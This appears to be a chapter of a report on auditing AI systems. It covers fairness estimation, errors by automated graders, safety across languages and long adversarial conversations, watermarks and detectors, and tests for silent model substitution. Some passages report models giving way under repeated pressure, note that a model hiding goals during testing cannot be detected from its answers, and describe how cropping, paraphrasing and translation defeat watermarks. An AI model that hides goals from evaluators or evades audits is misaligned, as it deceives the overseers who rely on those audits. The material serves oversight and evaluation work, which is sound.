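Inspectors can also ask fewer questions when measuring how differently a model treats two groups. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) introduced a method for this, called BAFA, in *Audit Me If You Can* and tested it on a model that scores online comments for hate speech. They measured how reliably the model scored toxic comments higher than harmless ones. The fairness gap is the difference in this reliability between two groups, such as comments about men and comments about women.

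BAFA begins by sending the audited model a small, balanced set of comments to score. It then trains two much smaller models that both roughly reproduce the scores received so far, one with the largest possible fairness gap and one with the smallest. The true gap should lie between those two values. BAFA then sends the comments on which the small models disagree most, because those scores will best narrow the range. It repeats the process until the two estimates are close together.

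For the first test, the researchers deliberately built a biased model with a gap of about 0.14 on a scale where 0 means equal treatment. To measure the gap to within 0.02, BAFA needed an average of 144 queries. Random sampling balanced between the groups needed 5,956, about 41 times as many. If a provider allowed one request every ten seconds, BAFA would cut the wait from more than 16 hours to 24 minutes. The exact saving is uncertain because the number of queries needed for random sampling varied widely from run to run.

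In the second, more realistic test, Hartmann and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to guess people's occupations from short biographies and compared its accuracy for men and women. The gap was much smaller, and BAFA needed 340 queries instead of 1,748, about a fifth as many. For a looser estimate, to within 0.05, it needed 148 instead of 212. During the first 100 or so queries, BAFA was less accurate than random sampling.

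BAFA needs a large set of examples whose correct answers and group membership are known, and repeatedly training its small models takes a lot of computing power. Its upper and lower estimates were less dependable for GPT-4.1-mini, which differs greatly from the small models used to imitate it. The researchers describe the result as a kind of certificate, but only for one measure, one set of data and one moment, so a model with a tiny fairness gap in its guesses about occupations may still insult women in conversation.

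BAFA estimates the size of a known kind of problem, whereas red-teaming looks for failures without measuring how common they are. An inspector who finds 50 dangerous answers after a week of clever prompts has learned a lot about the model's weaknesses, but can't say how often ordinary users will see such answers.

### Human and automated graders

Grading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so testers increasingly give the job to another language model. Its mistakes can change the result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how:

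measured pass rate = (true pass rate × share of good answers the grader accepts) + (true failure rate × share of bad answers the grader misses).

Suppose 15% of a chatbot's answers are bad, and the grader accepts 99% of the good answers and 40% of the bad ones. The measured pass rate is 0.85 × 0.99 + 0.15 × 0.40, or about 90.2%, so the chatbot passes the Chinese test when it should clearly fail. An overly strict grader can fail a chatbot that should pass. If the grader rejects 8% of good answers and 90% of bad ones, a chatbot with a true pass rate of 95% will score just under 88%.

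An inspector can correct for this by having people grade a sample of the same answers and measuring how often the automated grader is wrong. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use those error rates to set a pass mark. For the lenient grader above, a true failure rate of 10% would produce a flagged rate of 1% + (60% − 1%) × 10%, or 6.9%. The chatbot should pass only if its flagged rate is below 6.9% by some margin, because the grader's error rates are estimates. The chatbot in the example has a flagged rate of about 9.9%, so it would fail.

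This method treats the model as unsafe until the evidence shows otherwise. It can also be more informative than using the human grades alone, if the automated grader is good enough. With a poor grader, the correction can make the estimate worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that the correction becomes very sensitive to small errors as the grader gets closer to guessing. If the grader is only ten percentage points more likely to flag a bad answer than a good one, a two-point error in the measured pass rate becomes a 20-point error in the corrected one. The paper also warns against measuring a grader's accuracy on one model's answers and applying the result to another's.

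How good the graders are depends heavily on what they grade. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models, including ones from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, grade the same answers. Some of the answers concerned violence and other obvious harms, and the rest involved regulated advice or automated decisions in areas such as finance and hiring.

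The researchers measured agreement among six graders on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The graders scored 0.60 on whether English answers about violence and similar harms were safe. They scored −0.04 on advice and decisions, even though their verdicts matched about 74% of the time. The 74% is misleading because most graders called most answers safe. Two graders who each called a random 95% of answers safe would agree about 90% of the time.

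One grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, marked most of the advice as unsafe on the grounds that an AI model should not give such advice. Another marked an English answer as safe but its Hindi translation as unsafe for lacking a warning, although the English version lacked one too. The study had no human verdicts for comparison, so it doesn't show which grader was right. But if six graders disagree this much, a company could change its score by choosing a different grader.

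Automated graders do better in some settings. *Generative Responsible AI Data Evaluation Schema (GRAIDES) for AI Assurance* (2026) tested a system for local government and found that an automated grader closely matched human graders on most measures of quality, though it gave much lower scores for conciseness. The results for safety were less clear.

The Chinese output test doesn't require companies to measure their software's error rate. The separate check by human graders provides some protection, since the model must pass both checks. But graders also make mistakes, especially on borderline answers, and they use the company's own rules to decide what to look for.

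### Wording, language and long conversations

Small changes in wording can make a model switch between refusing a harmful request and helping with it. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research that found this in 5% to 20% of cases. A test bank with only one version of each question can therefore miss many failures that a slightly different wording would expose.

Test results also vary by language. Government AI institutes and offices from Singapore, Japan, the European Union and six other members of an international network tested two models in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human graders accepted an average of 85% of one model's answers and 74% of the other's. Acceptance rates in most languages were slightly lower than in English, usually by no more than 10 to 15 percentage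 points. The models were weakest at resisting attempts to trick them into breaking their rules, with acceptance rates of only about 50% in some languages. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in several other languages.

The automated grader disagreed with human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15% of the Telugu answers and 10.6% of the Mandarin answers. The Chinese standard allows 10% of answers to be bad, so the disagreement rate in Mandarin was larger than the whole allowance. In the most common kind of disagreement, the model gave a warning and then harmful information, and the automated grader accepted the answer because of the warning. For example, one user asked about running a DNA test on another person's hair. The model explained what the test required and suggested talking to a lawyer. The automated grader approved the answer, but the human graders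 thought it encouraged the test.

Vij and colleagues mostly tested each language once, with few human graders, so small differences between languages may not mean much. Translation also caused problems. One question relied on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* being under copyright, but the graders of the Cantonese answers were applying Canadian law, and the poem's copyright in Canada had expired in 2016, so the question was useless as a test of copyright violations.

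A model's political answers can also change with the language of the question. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. An English-only test could miss this. The Chinese standard sensibly requires questions in every supported language, but it doesn't set a minimum number for each one.

Most tests ask a question, grade the answer and move on, while real users can keep pressing. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, had a second copy of each model play a user who wouldn't give up on a harmful request. They ran 2,500 long conversations for each of three models and two requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. The table gives the share of safe answers at the first, sixth and fifty-first reply:

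| Model | Medical advice | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90%, 46%, 28% | 100%, 55%, 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100%, 43%, 22% | 100%, 61%, 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 85%, 38%, 15% | 100%, 52%, 36% |

The sixth-reply figures come from a separate experiment that followed every branch of shorter conversations. All three models would have scored perfectly on the weapons request if the test had stopped after one answer. Salmani and Lewis also found that the simulated user's messages often became less harmful later, while the model's answers kept getting worse. They suggest that earlier concessions stay in the conversation and make further ones more likely.

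The study covers only two requests and three fairly small models, and an automated grader judged every answer. The weapons figures are probably more reliable than the medical ones, because Vishnubhotla and colleagues' graders disagreed so much about advice. Few ordinary users would repeat a dangerous request fifty times, but someone determined to get the answer might, and could automate it.

Models can also answer badly in less hostile conversations. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) used a model to play a child who asked follow-up questions. Answers often got worse as the conversation continued, even from models that scored high on single questions, and telling the tested models they were talking to a child didn't prevent this. In *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), longer conversations changed the ranking of models. DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third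 to eighth, while GLM-4-32B rose from sixth to first. A parent or school choosing a chatbot from the single-question ranking could have picked one that ranked much lower in longer conversations.

### Proving a failure and ruling one out

One bad answer is enough to disprove a claim that a model never gives such answers. ChinAI reports that Peking University researchers found that the short prompt "The distance between two paths in a tree" could make DeepSeek's R1 reason endlessly. They didn't need the weights, a large sample or an estimate of how often it happened. An inspector who finds such a failure should still save the full exchange, repeat the test and have a person check the verdict, since the provider may dispute it.

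*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that engineers can sometimes prove how conventional software will behave but have to rely mainly on testing for AI, and that no finite set of tests can prove that a fault never occurs. A larger question bank lowers the failure rate that could go unnoticed, but never to zero, and regulators learn little from it about the kinds of question it leaves out.

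*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) examines whether outside testing can verify the claims that AI laws and policies ask companies to support. It argues that such testing can show that a model has a particular ability, or establish limits on bias and on errors under specified conditions, but can't show that a model has no hidden goals or never deceives people. A model that hides a goal during testing can give the same answers as one that has no such goal, so an inspector can't tell from the answers which it is.

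A claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability is also hard to confirm from outside. One success at writing working malware shows that the model can do it, but a failure could mean either that the model can't or that the tester asked badly.

Between these extremes, an outside test can support a limited claim, such as "this model fails on less than 1% of questions of this kind". Such a claim is often what a regulator needs, but someone has to decide how much failure is acceptable. Levy and Perl say that no major regulatory framework has set a measurable limit. China's 90% pass mark is at least a partial exception, though it applies the same limit to a rude remark as to incitement to violence. Aviation engineers, by contrast, set the limit according to the danger. For critical functions such as flight control, the acceptable probability of failure is one in a billion per hour.

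Levy and Perl propose that a public authority first choose an acceptable failure rate and the range of situations it applies to. A statistical tool would then make many small random changes to the model's inputs and calculate an upper limit on how often the model fails. The tool doesn't need the model's weights, but it needs the model's confidence scores, which many commercial services don't provide. It also assumes that these scores follow a bell curve, possibly after a mathematical adjustment. It measures only accidental failures, so a certified model could still fail when someone spends a few hours looking for a prompt that defeats it.

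## Labels, watermarks and detectors: checking AI-generated content

Inspectors who test a chatbot know which service wrote the answers, but when they find a video on social media, they usually don't know which service made it and may not know whether anyone used AI. They may be able to find out from a visible label, a signed record inside the file or a watermark hidden in the content. If the content carries no mark, they can try a detector that looks for statistical signs of AI. China, the European Union, California and India now require labels or hidden marks, so inspectors also have to check whether companies apply them.

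### How labels and signed records work

A visible label is a word, icon or logo on or beside the content. Anyone can read it, but whoever publishes the content can add a false one or leave it out, so a label alone is only the publisher's claim.

Metadata is information that a file stores alongside the picture or sound, such as the date and the program that made it. Because plain metadata is easy to change, some generators sign it. The generator calculates a short fingerprint of the content, adds a statement such as "made with AI", and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can recalculate the fingerprint and check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody has altered the content or the statement, the check fails.

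The main industry standard for these signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which calls them Content Credentials. These records often get lost. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) explains that social media platforms often strip metadata from uploads to save bandwidth and protect privacy.

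### How watermarks work

A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive when the metadata is lost. In an image, it may be a pattern of pixel changes too faint to see. Some image models turn random noise into a picture, and their developers can put the pattern in that noise. Reading the watermark requires a matching algorithm or key, which the provider may not share.

Text watermarks work by influencing which words the model chooses. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes SynthID-Text, which Google has used in Gemini since 2024. Anthropic uses a version of it in every Claude model released after 2 August 2026. At each step, a language model usually has several acceptable next tokens. The system draws a few candidates according to the model's probabilities, then uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to give each candidate a random-looking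 number. It compares the candidates in rounds, and the one with the higher number advances. A detector with the same key recalculates the numbers for a finished text and averages them. The average is slightly higher for watermarked text.

A watermark is easier to detect in a longer passage, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the key favours half of all words, and the watermark raises the share of favoured words in a text from 50% to 56%. A passage of 200 words would contain about 100 favoured words without the watermark and 112 with it. By chance, about one unwatermarked passage in 100 would contain 117 or more. A detector with a threshold of 117 would therefore catch only about a quarter of the watermarked passages. At the same false-alarm rate, it would catch about half at 400 words and more than nine in ten at 1,000 words.

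Providers can also keep fingerprints or logs of what their systems produce and check a suspicious item against them. This works even if the item has lost its marks, but the provider has to store information about everything its users generate.

### Detectors for unmarked content

After-the-fact detectors, also called forensic detectors, need no help from the provider. Some are classifiers trained on examples of human and AI-made content, while others measure how predictable a text is to a language model. Their accuracy depends on how much AI output differs from human work, and that difference can shrink as models improve.

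OpenAI released a text detector of this kind in January 2023 and reported that it caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. The company withdrew it within months, citing low accuracy. Nemecek and colleagues note that such detectors flag non-native English writers more often because a limited vocabulary looks predictable. A watermark detector looks for a key instead of a style, so it doesn't have this bias, though it may work better in some languages than in others.

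Newer tools cover video. Nvidia's detector looks for statistical traces that AI tends to leave and scores every frame. EBU Spotlight (2026), published by the European Broadcasting Union, reported mixed results with a demonstration version.

### What the law requires

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025, and a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, sets the technical details. Providers must add a visible label and another in the file's metadata, and platforms must check the metadata, according to Legal 500. On an image, the height of the visible label's text must be at least 5% of the length of the image's shortest side.

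Under the Chinese measures, the label a platform applies also depends on the evidence that content is AI-made. If the metadata identifies it as AI-made, the platform must say so. If only the uploader says so, the platform tells viewers that the content may be AI-made. If there is no such metadata or declaration but the platform finds traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected AI-made. A provider can supply content without a visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling, but must keep a record of the recipient for at least six months.

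In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to mark generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. Organisations that use generative AI systems must visibly disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it or has editorial control. National market surveillance authorities enforce these rules, alongside the AI Office for the systems it supervises, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*.

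These duties began on 2 August 2026, with one extension. Amendments to the AI Act took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They gave generative systems already on the market until 2 December to add machine-readable marks, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. That extension has ended, and according to Wilson Sonsini it did not cover the other duties in Article 50.

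California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026. It applies to providers with more than a million monthly users and covers images, video and audio, but not text. Providers must embed a hidden disclosure, let users add a visible one, and offer a free tool that recognises the provider's own output. An amendment passed in 2025 requires large platforms, from 1 January 2027, to show users the origin data they find in files.

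India's rules on synthetic media took effect on 20 February 2026 as an amendment to its rules for online intermediaries. Services that create synthetic media must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata. Large social media platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and use technical tools to check the answer.

### The EU code of practice

Most large AI companies plan to meet the EU's marking duty by following the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026). The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories to the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. A company that doesn't sign must show that its own methods are equally adequate.

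Signatories generally have to put both signed metadata and a watermark in images, audio and video, and in text stored in files such as PDFs. The IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, says C2PA is the only technology that meets the code's description of signed metadata. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text needs neither.

Signatories must also offer a detection tool. It is generally free, and regulators, journalists and researchers can use it without limit. On request, it must provide a signed, timestamped result with a fingerprint of the item tested. An inspector can keep this result as evidence in case the provider later changes the tool or disputes the finding.

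Most of these tools recognise only their own company's marks, so someone checking an image of unknown origin may have to try several. OpenAI has adopted Google's SynthID watermark, but EBU Spotlight reports that OpenAI's tool still recognises only content made or edited with the company's own systems. The code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their tools work together, for example through a public signpost in the content that shows which detector to use.

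The code requires signatories to measure their error rates on varied content and after changes such as compression, cropping and paraphrasing, but it sets no maximum. China's test of chatbot answers, by contrast, has a 90% pass mark. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies can use their own, and a company that tests mainly large, detailed images will get better results than one that also tests small, plain ones.

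Market surveillance authorities can ask for a company's documentation and access to its marking and detection tools. With that access, an inspector can generate a few hundred items, make the ordinary edits listed in the code and count how many marks the detector still finds. The inspector should also run human-made content through the detector to count false alarms. Because the inspector knows where every item came from, a detector that works badly can't easily pass.

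### How many generators mark their output

Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 widely used image generators in a study published in March 2025, before the EU and California rules applied. They made at least two images with each, using one prompt for a PhD student and another that was usually for a deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then read the metadata, ran the available watermark detectors and checked each provider's documentation.

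The researchers found machine-readable marks in 19 of the 50 systems (38%), though five of the 19 marked only some of their images. Nine systems added a visible label, but five of those let users turn it off, so only four (8%) always labelled their images. Eight of the ten systems from companies that ran their own models used machine-readable marks, compared with 11 of the other 40. Many apps built on models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs lacked the watermark that those developers provide. A regulator that checks only the best-known companies could therefore greatly overestimate how common marking is. Some systems that appeared unmarked may have used watermarks that only the provider can read, although the researchers also counted marks that providers described in their documentation.

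Indicator, a publication about digital deception, tested AI companies' detection tools with the human rights group WITNESS in August 2026. Its report, *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, covers 243 tests and 13 companies with enough users for California's law to apply. Seven didn't appear to have a dedicated public detector. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised every image from its own generator.

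### How many platforms show a label

Marks help the public only if platforms keep them or turn them into labels. In an October 2025 audit, Indicator published 516 posts containing AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%.

Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a second audit, in March 2026, of more than 200 items made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the items, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105, or 14%. The results also depended on the device used to upload the item and the generator that made it, and some of the platforms' failures began with the generator. According to the IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026),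 LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI, but Meta didn't seem to be adding Content Credentials to images from its own meta.ai.

The Washington Post ran a narrower test with a video from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. None of the platforms it tried kept the Content Credentials or let users see them, according to an account in the AI Incident Database. Only YouTube indicated that the video wasn't real, in a description that viewers had to click to see.

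All these testers made or chose the content themselves, so they knew it was AI-made. The research group AI Forensics instead looked at what users find when they search. About half of the posts with AI imagery in TikTok's results had a label, compared with 23% on Instagram, though the Instagram figure comes from only 13 posts. This method better reflects what people see, but the researchers had to judge which images were AI-made, and they may have missed the most convincing ones.

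### Errors after ordinary editing

People often crop pictures before sharing them. In July 2026 Reuters generated 40 images with Meta's Muse Image and ran them through Meta's detector, which looks for an invisible watermark called Content Seal. The detector verified all 40 originals, but failed to verify 55% of them after Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their original size, according to the Reuters report on GDN Online.

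Because the test used only 40 images, the true failure rate for crops like these could be between about 40% and 69%. Meta said the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could remove the signal. Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist quoted in University at Buffalo's *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped* (2026), says that resizing and heavy compression can also weaken a watermark, depending on its design. The Reuters result is therefore a poor guide to other companies' watermarks.

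Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of the SynthID-Text watermark on two open-weight models. When set to wrongly flag 1% of unwatermarked texts, the detector caught 39% of watermarked 200-token passages and 56% to 59% of 400-token passages. The EU code requires watermarks in plain text longer than 200 tokens, so a detector like this one would miss about six in ten of the shortest passages covered. The code acknowledges this problem and, for now, lets companies restrict their text detectors to verified experts. Google's and Anthropic's own detectors may perform better, because the researchers used a simple scoring method and could not test those detectors.

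The detector did little better than guessing on computer code. In code, often only one next token makes sense, which leaves few choices for the watermarking key to influence. In 25% to 31% of cases, the code was identical with and without the watermark. Earlier studies show that a text watermark usually remains detectable after light editing, but that paraphrasing weakens it considerably and translation usually destroys it.

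### What outsiders can't check about a watermark

When Anthropic announced its watermark, some users objected that it would make Claude's writing and code worse or secretly identify them. Anthropic denied both. Nemecek and colleagues could test the claim about quality only on the public version of the watermark. They found that watermarking changed the quality of ordinary prose no more than rerunning the model with a different random starting point did. The share of programs that worked fell by about three percentage points on one model and didn't measurably change on the other.

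The claim about identity is harder to check. The published method hides no personal information in the text. But if a company gave each customer a different key, it could trace a text by finding which key matched, and the text would look the same to everybody else. An inspector would need to see how the company creates and assigns its keys. No independent body is yet responsible for checking this, so users have to rely on what Anthropic tells them.

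### Why a good detector can be wrong most of the time

As with membership inference, how far to trust a flag depends partly on how common the real cases are among the items tested:

share of flags that are right = (AI items correctly flagged) ÷ (AI items correctly flagged + human items wrongly flagged).

Take an invented detector that catches 95% of AI-made items and wrongly flags 2% of human ones, and run it on 10,000 items:

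| | 1% of items are AI-made | 50% of items are AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| AI items flagged | 95 of 100 | 4,750 of 5,000 |
| Human items flagged | 198 of 9,900 | 100 of 5,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 32% | 98% |

About two in three of the detector's flags are wrong in the first case, compared with one in 50 in the second. A teacher whose students rarely use AI is closer to the first case, while an inspector examining accounts already reported for AI fakes may be closer to the second. In both cases, the detector's owner could truthfully advertise that it catches 95% of AI content.

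A second detector with the same error rates would help a great deal if its mistakes were independent of the first's. When 1% of the items are AI-made, about 96% of the items both flagged would then be AI-made. But two detectors that look for the same kind of predictable writing will often wrongly flag the same people's work. A different kind of evidence, such as an earlier draft, the camera's original file or a signed record, is more useful.

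Watermark detectors have the same problem when their threshold is loose. If 1% of texts carried the watermark, only 28% of flags would be correct at the error rates Nemecek and colleagues measured for 200 tokens. A provider can choose a much stricter threshold, but the detector then needs far more text. In the simplified example above, a detector given 5,000 words would catch nearly every watermarked text, with one false alarm in a million.

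### What a mark proves, and what a missing mark proves

A valid signature shows that whoever holds the key signed a statement about that exact file. Unless somebody has stolen or misused the key, the signature is strong evidence of where the file came from. A watermark match under a strict threshold is strong evidence that a particular company's system produced or edited the content. A flag from an after-the-fact detector justifies a closer look but is too weak to support a penalty by itself.

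Even a genuine mark doesn't show that the content is false or that a machine wrote all of it. Anthropic acknowledges that text that a person wrote and Claude edited also carries the watermark. A student who asked Claude to correct the grammar in an essay could therefore face the same accusation as one who asked it to write the whole essay. Nobody outside the company knows how often its detector will flag such edited text.

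A missing mark is much weaker evidence, because the generator may never have added one, the platform may have removed it, or the image may be older than the law. Suppose half of the images that an inspector collects from Instagram are AI-made, and that Instagram labels AI-made images at the rate in the March audit but never labels human-made ones. Out of 1,000 images, 71 would have a label. About 429 of the other 929 would be AI-made, so the absence of a label lowers the chance that an image is AI-made only from 50% to 46%.

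The absence of a mark is much more informative when an inspector has just downloaded the file from the generator. No platform or other user has had a chance to change it, so if the provider's own detector finds nothing, either the mark is missing or the detector doesn't work.

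## Whether the model inspected is the model people use

A test of a chatbot's answers or its watermark covers the version the inspector used that day. A provider can pass honestly in January and be running something different by March, and inspectors can't detect the change from the January result.

### How a service changes under the same name

A provider may retrain a model without changing its name. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, call these changes silent updates and warn that they can weaken safety limits or break software that relies on the old behaviour. A provider may also send some users to a different version, or to a compressed copy that stores the weights less precisely and costs less to run.

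Some changes to a deployed system leave the model's weights the same. Facchini (2026) notes in *Auditing a Moving Target* that when Anthropic brought back Fable 5 on 1 July 2026, the model had the same weights but a new safety filter. On three occasions in 2025, the version of xAI's Grok on the social network X ran with altered system instructions, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). xAI blamed two of these incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

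Providers can also fail to notice that their service has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that infrastructure bugs made some of Claude's answers worse in 2025 and took weeks to detect. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

Finally, a system may behave differently when someone examines it, as has happened with other technology. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta tracked what Japanese regulators searched for in its advertising library and removed the scam adverts they would have found. The regulators' searches were accurate but gave a false picture of what ordinary users saw.

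### The same audit a year later

Facchini measured how long an audit result lasts by running an audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 requests in total. In the audit, language models acted as a venture capital fund, read a pitch for a start-up and decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied.

Of the four models in the first audit, the providers had retired two by the second, and a third was no longer available through the channel Facchini had used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 remained under the same name, which includes a date to mark it as a fixed version. In 2025 it gave founders from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua an average of €16,950 more than founders from less prestigious universities, and a year later it gave them €12,966 more. An advantage for founders with French names, 0.3 standard deviations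 in 2025, had disappeared.

The nine effects that Facchini measured had changed as a group (p = 0.005). But the study used only 36 founder names, and no single change was statistically significant after allowing for this and for testing nine effects at once. The result is therefore good evidence that something changed, but weaker evidence about which effects did. When Facchini repeated the test five weeks later, GPT-4.1's preference for elite universities was almost the same as in September 2026, so the change over the year was probably more than ordinary variation between runs.

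Other models changed faster. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for founders from elite universities rose from about €37,000 to about €71,000 in five weeks, although the API returned the same model name throughout. Three of the other models showed no clear change in that time.

Replacing a model can also shift a bias to an outcome the old test doesn't measure. Among founders who received money, DeepSeek's older model gave those from elite universities about €30,000 more than other founders, and its successor gave them about €9,000 more. But the gap in how often the two groups received any money grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. A regulator that measured only the amounts would have concluded that the newer model was fairer.

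Every model in every run favoured elite universities, so a regulator could still have learned the direction of the bias from an old audit. Facchini therefore recommends auditing several models of the same kind instead of relying on one. The study doesn't claim that the preference is unfair, since a degree might be useful information for investors.

Facchini admits several limits. The 2025 records don't include the name of the model that actually answered, and Facchini can't tell whether OpenAI changed the weights or the way it ran them. Facchini repeated the test only once per model, after five weeks, which isn't enough to measure normal variation, so Claude's jump could be noise. Facchini also developed the main hypotheses after collecting the first two rounds of data. The prompts were exactly the same in both years, though.

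Facchini also read the contracts and documentation of six companies and found that no contract guarantees a stable model or advance notice of a change. OpenAI and Mistral have a policy of giving six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, but each gave only three months' notice for a model in the study. Since 8 October 2026, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced this in a changelog, which an inspector who looked only at the model's answers would not see.

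### Comparing two sets of answers

An inspector who has a trusted copy of a model can check whether a service is running the same one. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a two-sample test, a standard statistical method for deciding whether two sets of observations come from the same source.

The inspector sends the same 20 to 25 prompts to the trusted copy and to the service, about ten times each. For each prompt, a program compares the answers in pairs and counts the positions where they have the same character. It then calculates

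difference = average similarity within the trusted set + average similarity within the service's set − 2 × average similarity between the sets.

If both sets come from the same model, the difference should be close to zero. To find out how large it could be by chance, the program mixes all the answers, repeatedly splits them at random into two new sets, and recalculates the difference each time. If the real difference is larger than in 99% of these random splits, the inspector can conclude, with a 1% risk of a false alarm, that the service differs from the trusted copy.

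In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used the method on 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses where software sends requests. Nine companies ran the endpoints and claimed that each served one of four Llama models, whose weights Meta had published. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's weights. Every Perplexity endpoint failed, and one's answers differed from the real Llama model's about as much as those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each test cost less than a dollar. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but the paper discloses this, and the researchers have published their code for others to check.

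Failing the test doesn't prove that a company swapped the model or made it worse. Compression, fine-tuning and at least one common kind of watermark can change a model's answers enough to make it fail, so a provider could fail partly because it marks its text as the law requires. The inspector has to ask what changed and decide whether the change matters.

The bigger obstacle is getting a trusted copy of the model to compare the service against. Anyone can download Llama, but only OpenAI has the weights of GPT-4.1. Without the weights, an outsider can only compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones. That can reveal a change since the last test, but not whether the version first tested was the one the provider had described.

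### Catching a substitute that answers only some requests

A provider could save money by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. If one answer in ten comes from the cheaper model, an auditor's average results hardly change. Cai, Shi and colleagues warn in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that mixing answers in this way can hide the substitution.

Another test from 2025, by Zhu and colleagues, needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The inspector uses a trusted copy of the model to generate about 100 answers to the same prompt, then ranks the service's answer among them, as described in *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025). Over many prompts, the genuine model's answers should be spread evenly across the ranks, while a different model's answers will tend to cluster at certain ranks.

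In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) tried both tests on a service that replaced 10% of its answers, using 200 requests, and neither test detected the replacements. The researchers had adapted the tests to tolerate many legitimate ways of running a model, which made the tests less sensitive. They need that tolerance because honest providers use different settings and rarely publish them.

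Their own method looks for individual answers that the claimed model would be very unlikely to write. The inspector runs a trusted copy over each answer and calculates

score = (how surprising the copy finds the words − how surprising it would find its own) ÷ standard deviation.

A provider's settings usually shift all the scores together, so the program first adjusts for the average shift. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. In one version of the test, up to seven such answers out of 200 are acceptable, because honest services sometimes produce that many.

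The table shows how often the method caught a substitution using 200 requests. Short answers had at most 30 tokens, and long answers had at most 400.

| Claimed model and substitute | 5% of answers replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, replaced by a cheaper Gemma model, long answers | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| The same models, short answers | 29% | 89% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by its previous release, long answers | 19% | 69% | 98% |
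| The same models, short answers | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by its previous release on the developer's own platform, long answers | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last row is the most worrying for inspectors, because an older version of the same model is an obvious substitute. Doubling the number of requests to 400 didn't help there, although it raised the figure in the row above from 33% to 62%. A pass is therefore fairly good evidence against a substitute from another family, but little evidence against a close relative of the claimed model.

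The method raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of tests on 26 endpoints whose providers appeared honest. But when Mei and colleagues left some common settings out of their definition of honest service, it wrongly flagged the developer's own short answers 27% of the time. Inspectors should therefore ask for a provider's settings before making an accusation.

A test costs less than 16 cents in API charges and takes a few minutes on one specialised chip, but it requires the claimed model's weights. If the model is closed, only the provider or an authority that can demand the weights, such as the European Commission, can run the test.

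### Watching for changes

Cheaper methods can check a service every hour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send it a single letter, "x", and ask for one token and the model's probabilities for the most likely tokens. The probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the researchers compare averages. In experiments, the method could detect fine-tuning on a single example.

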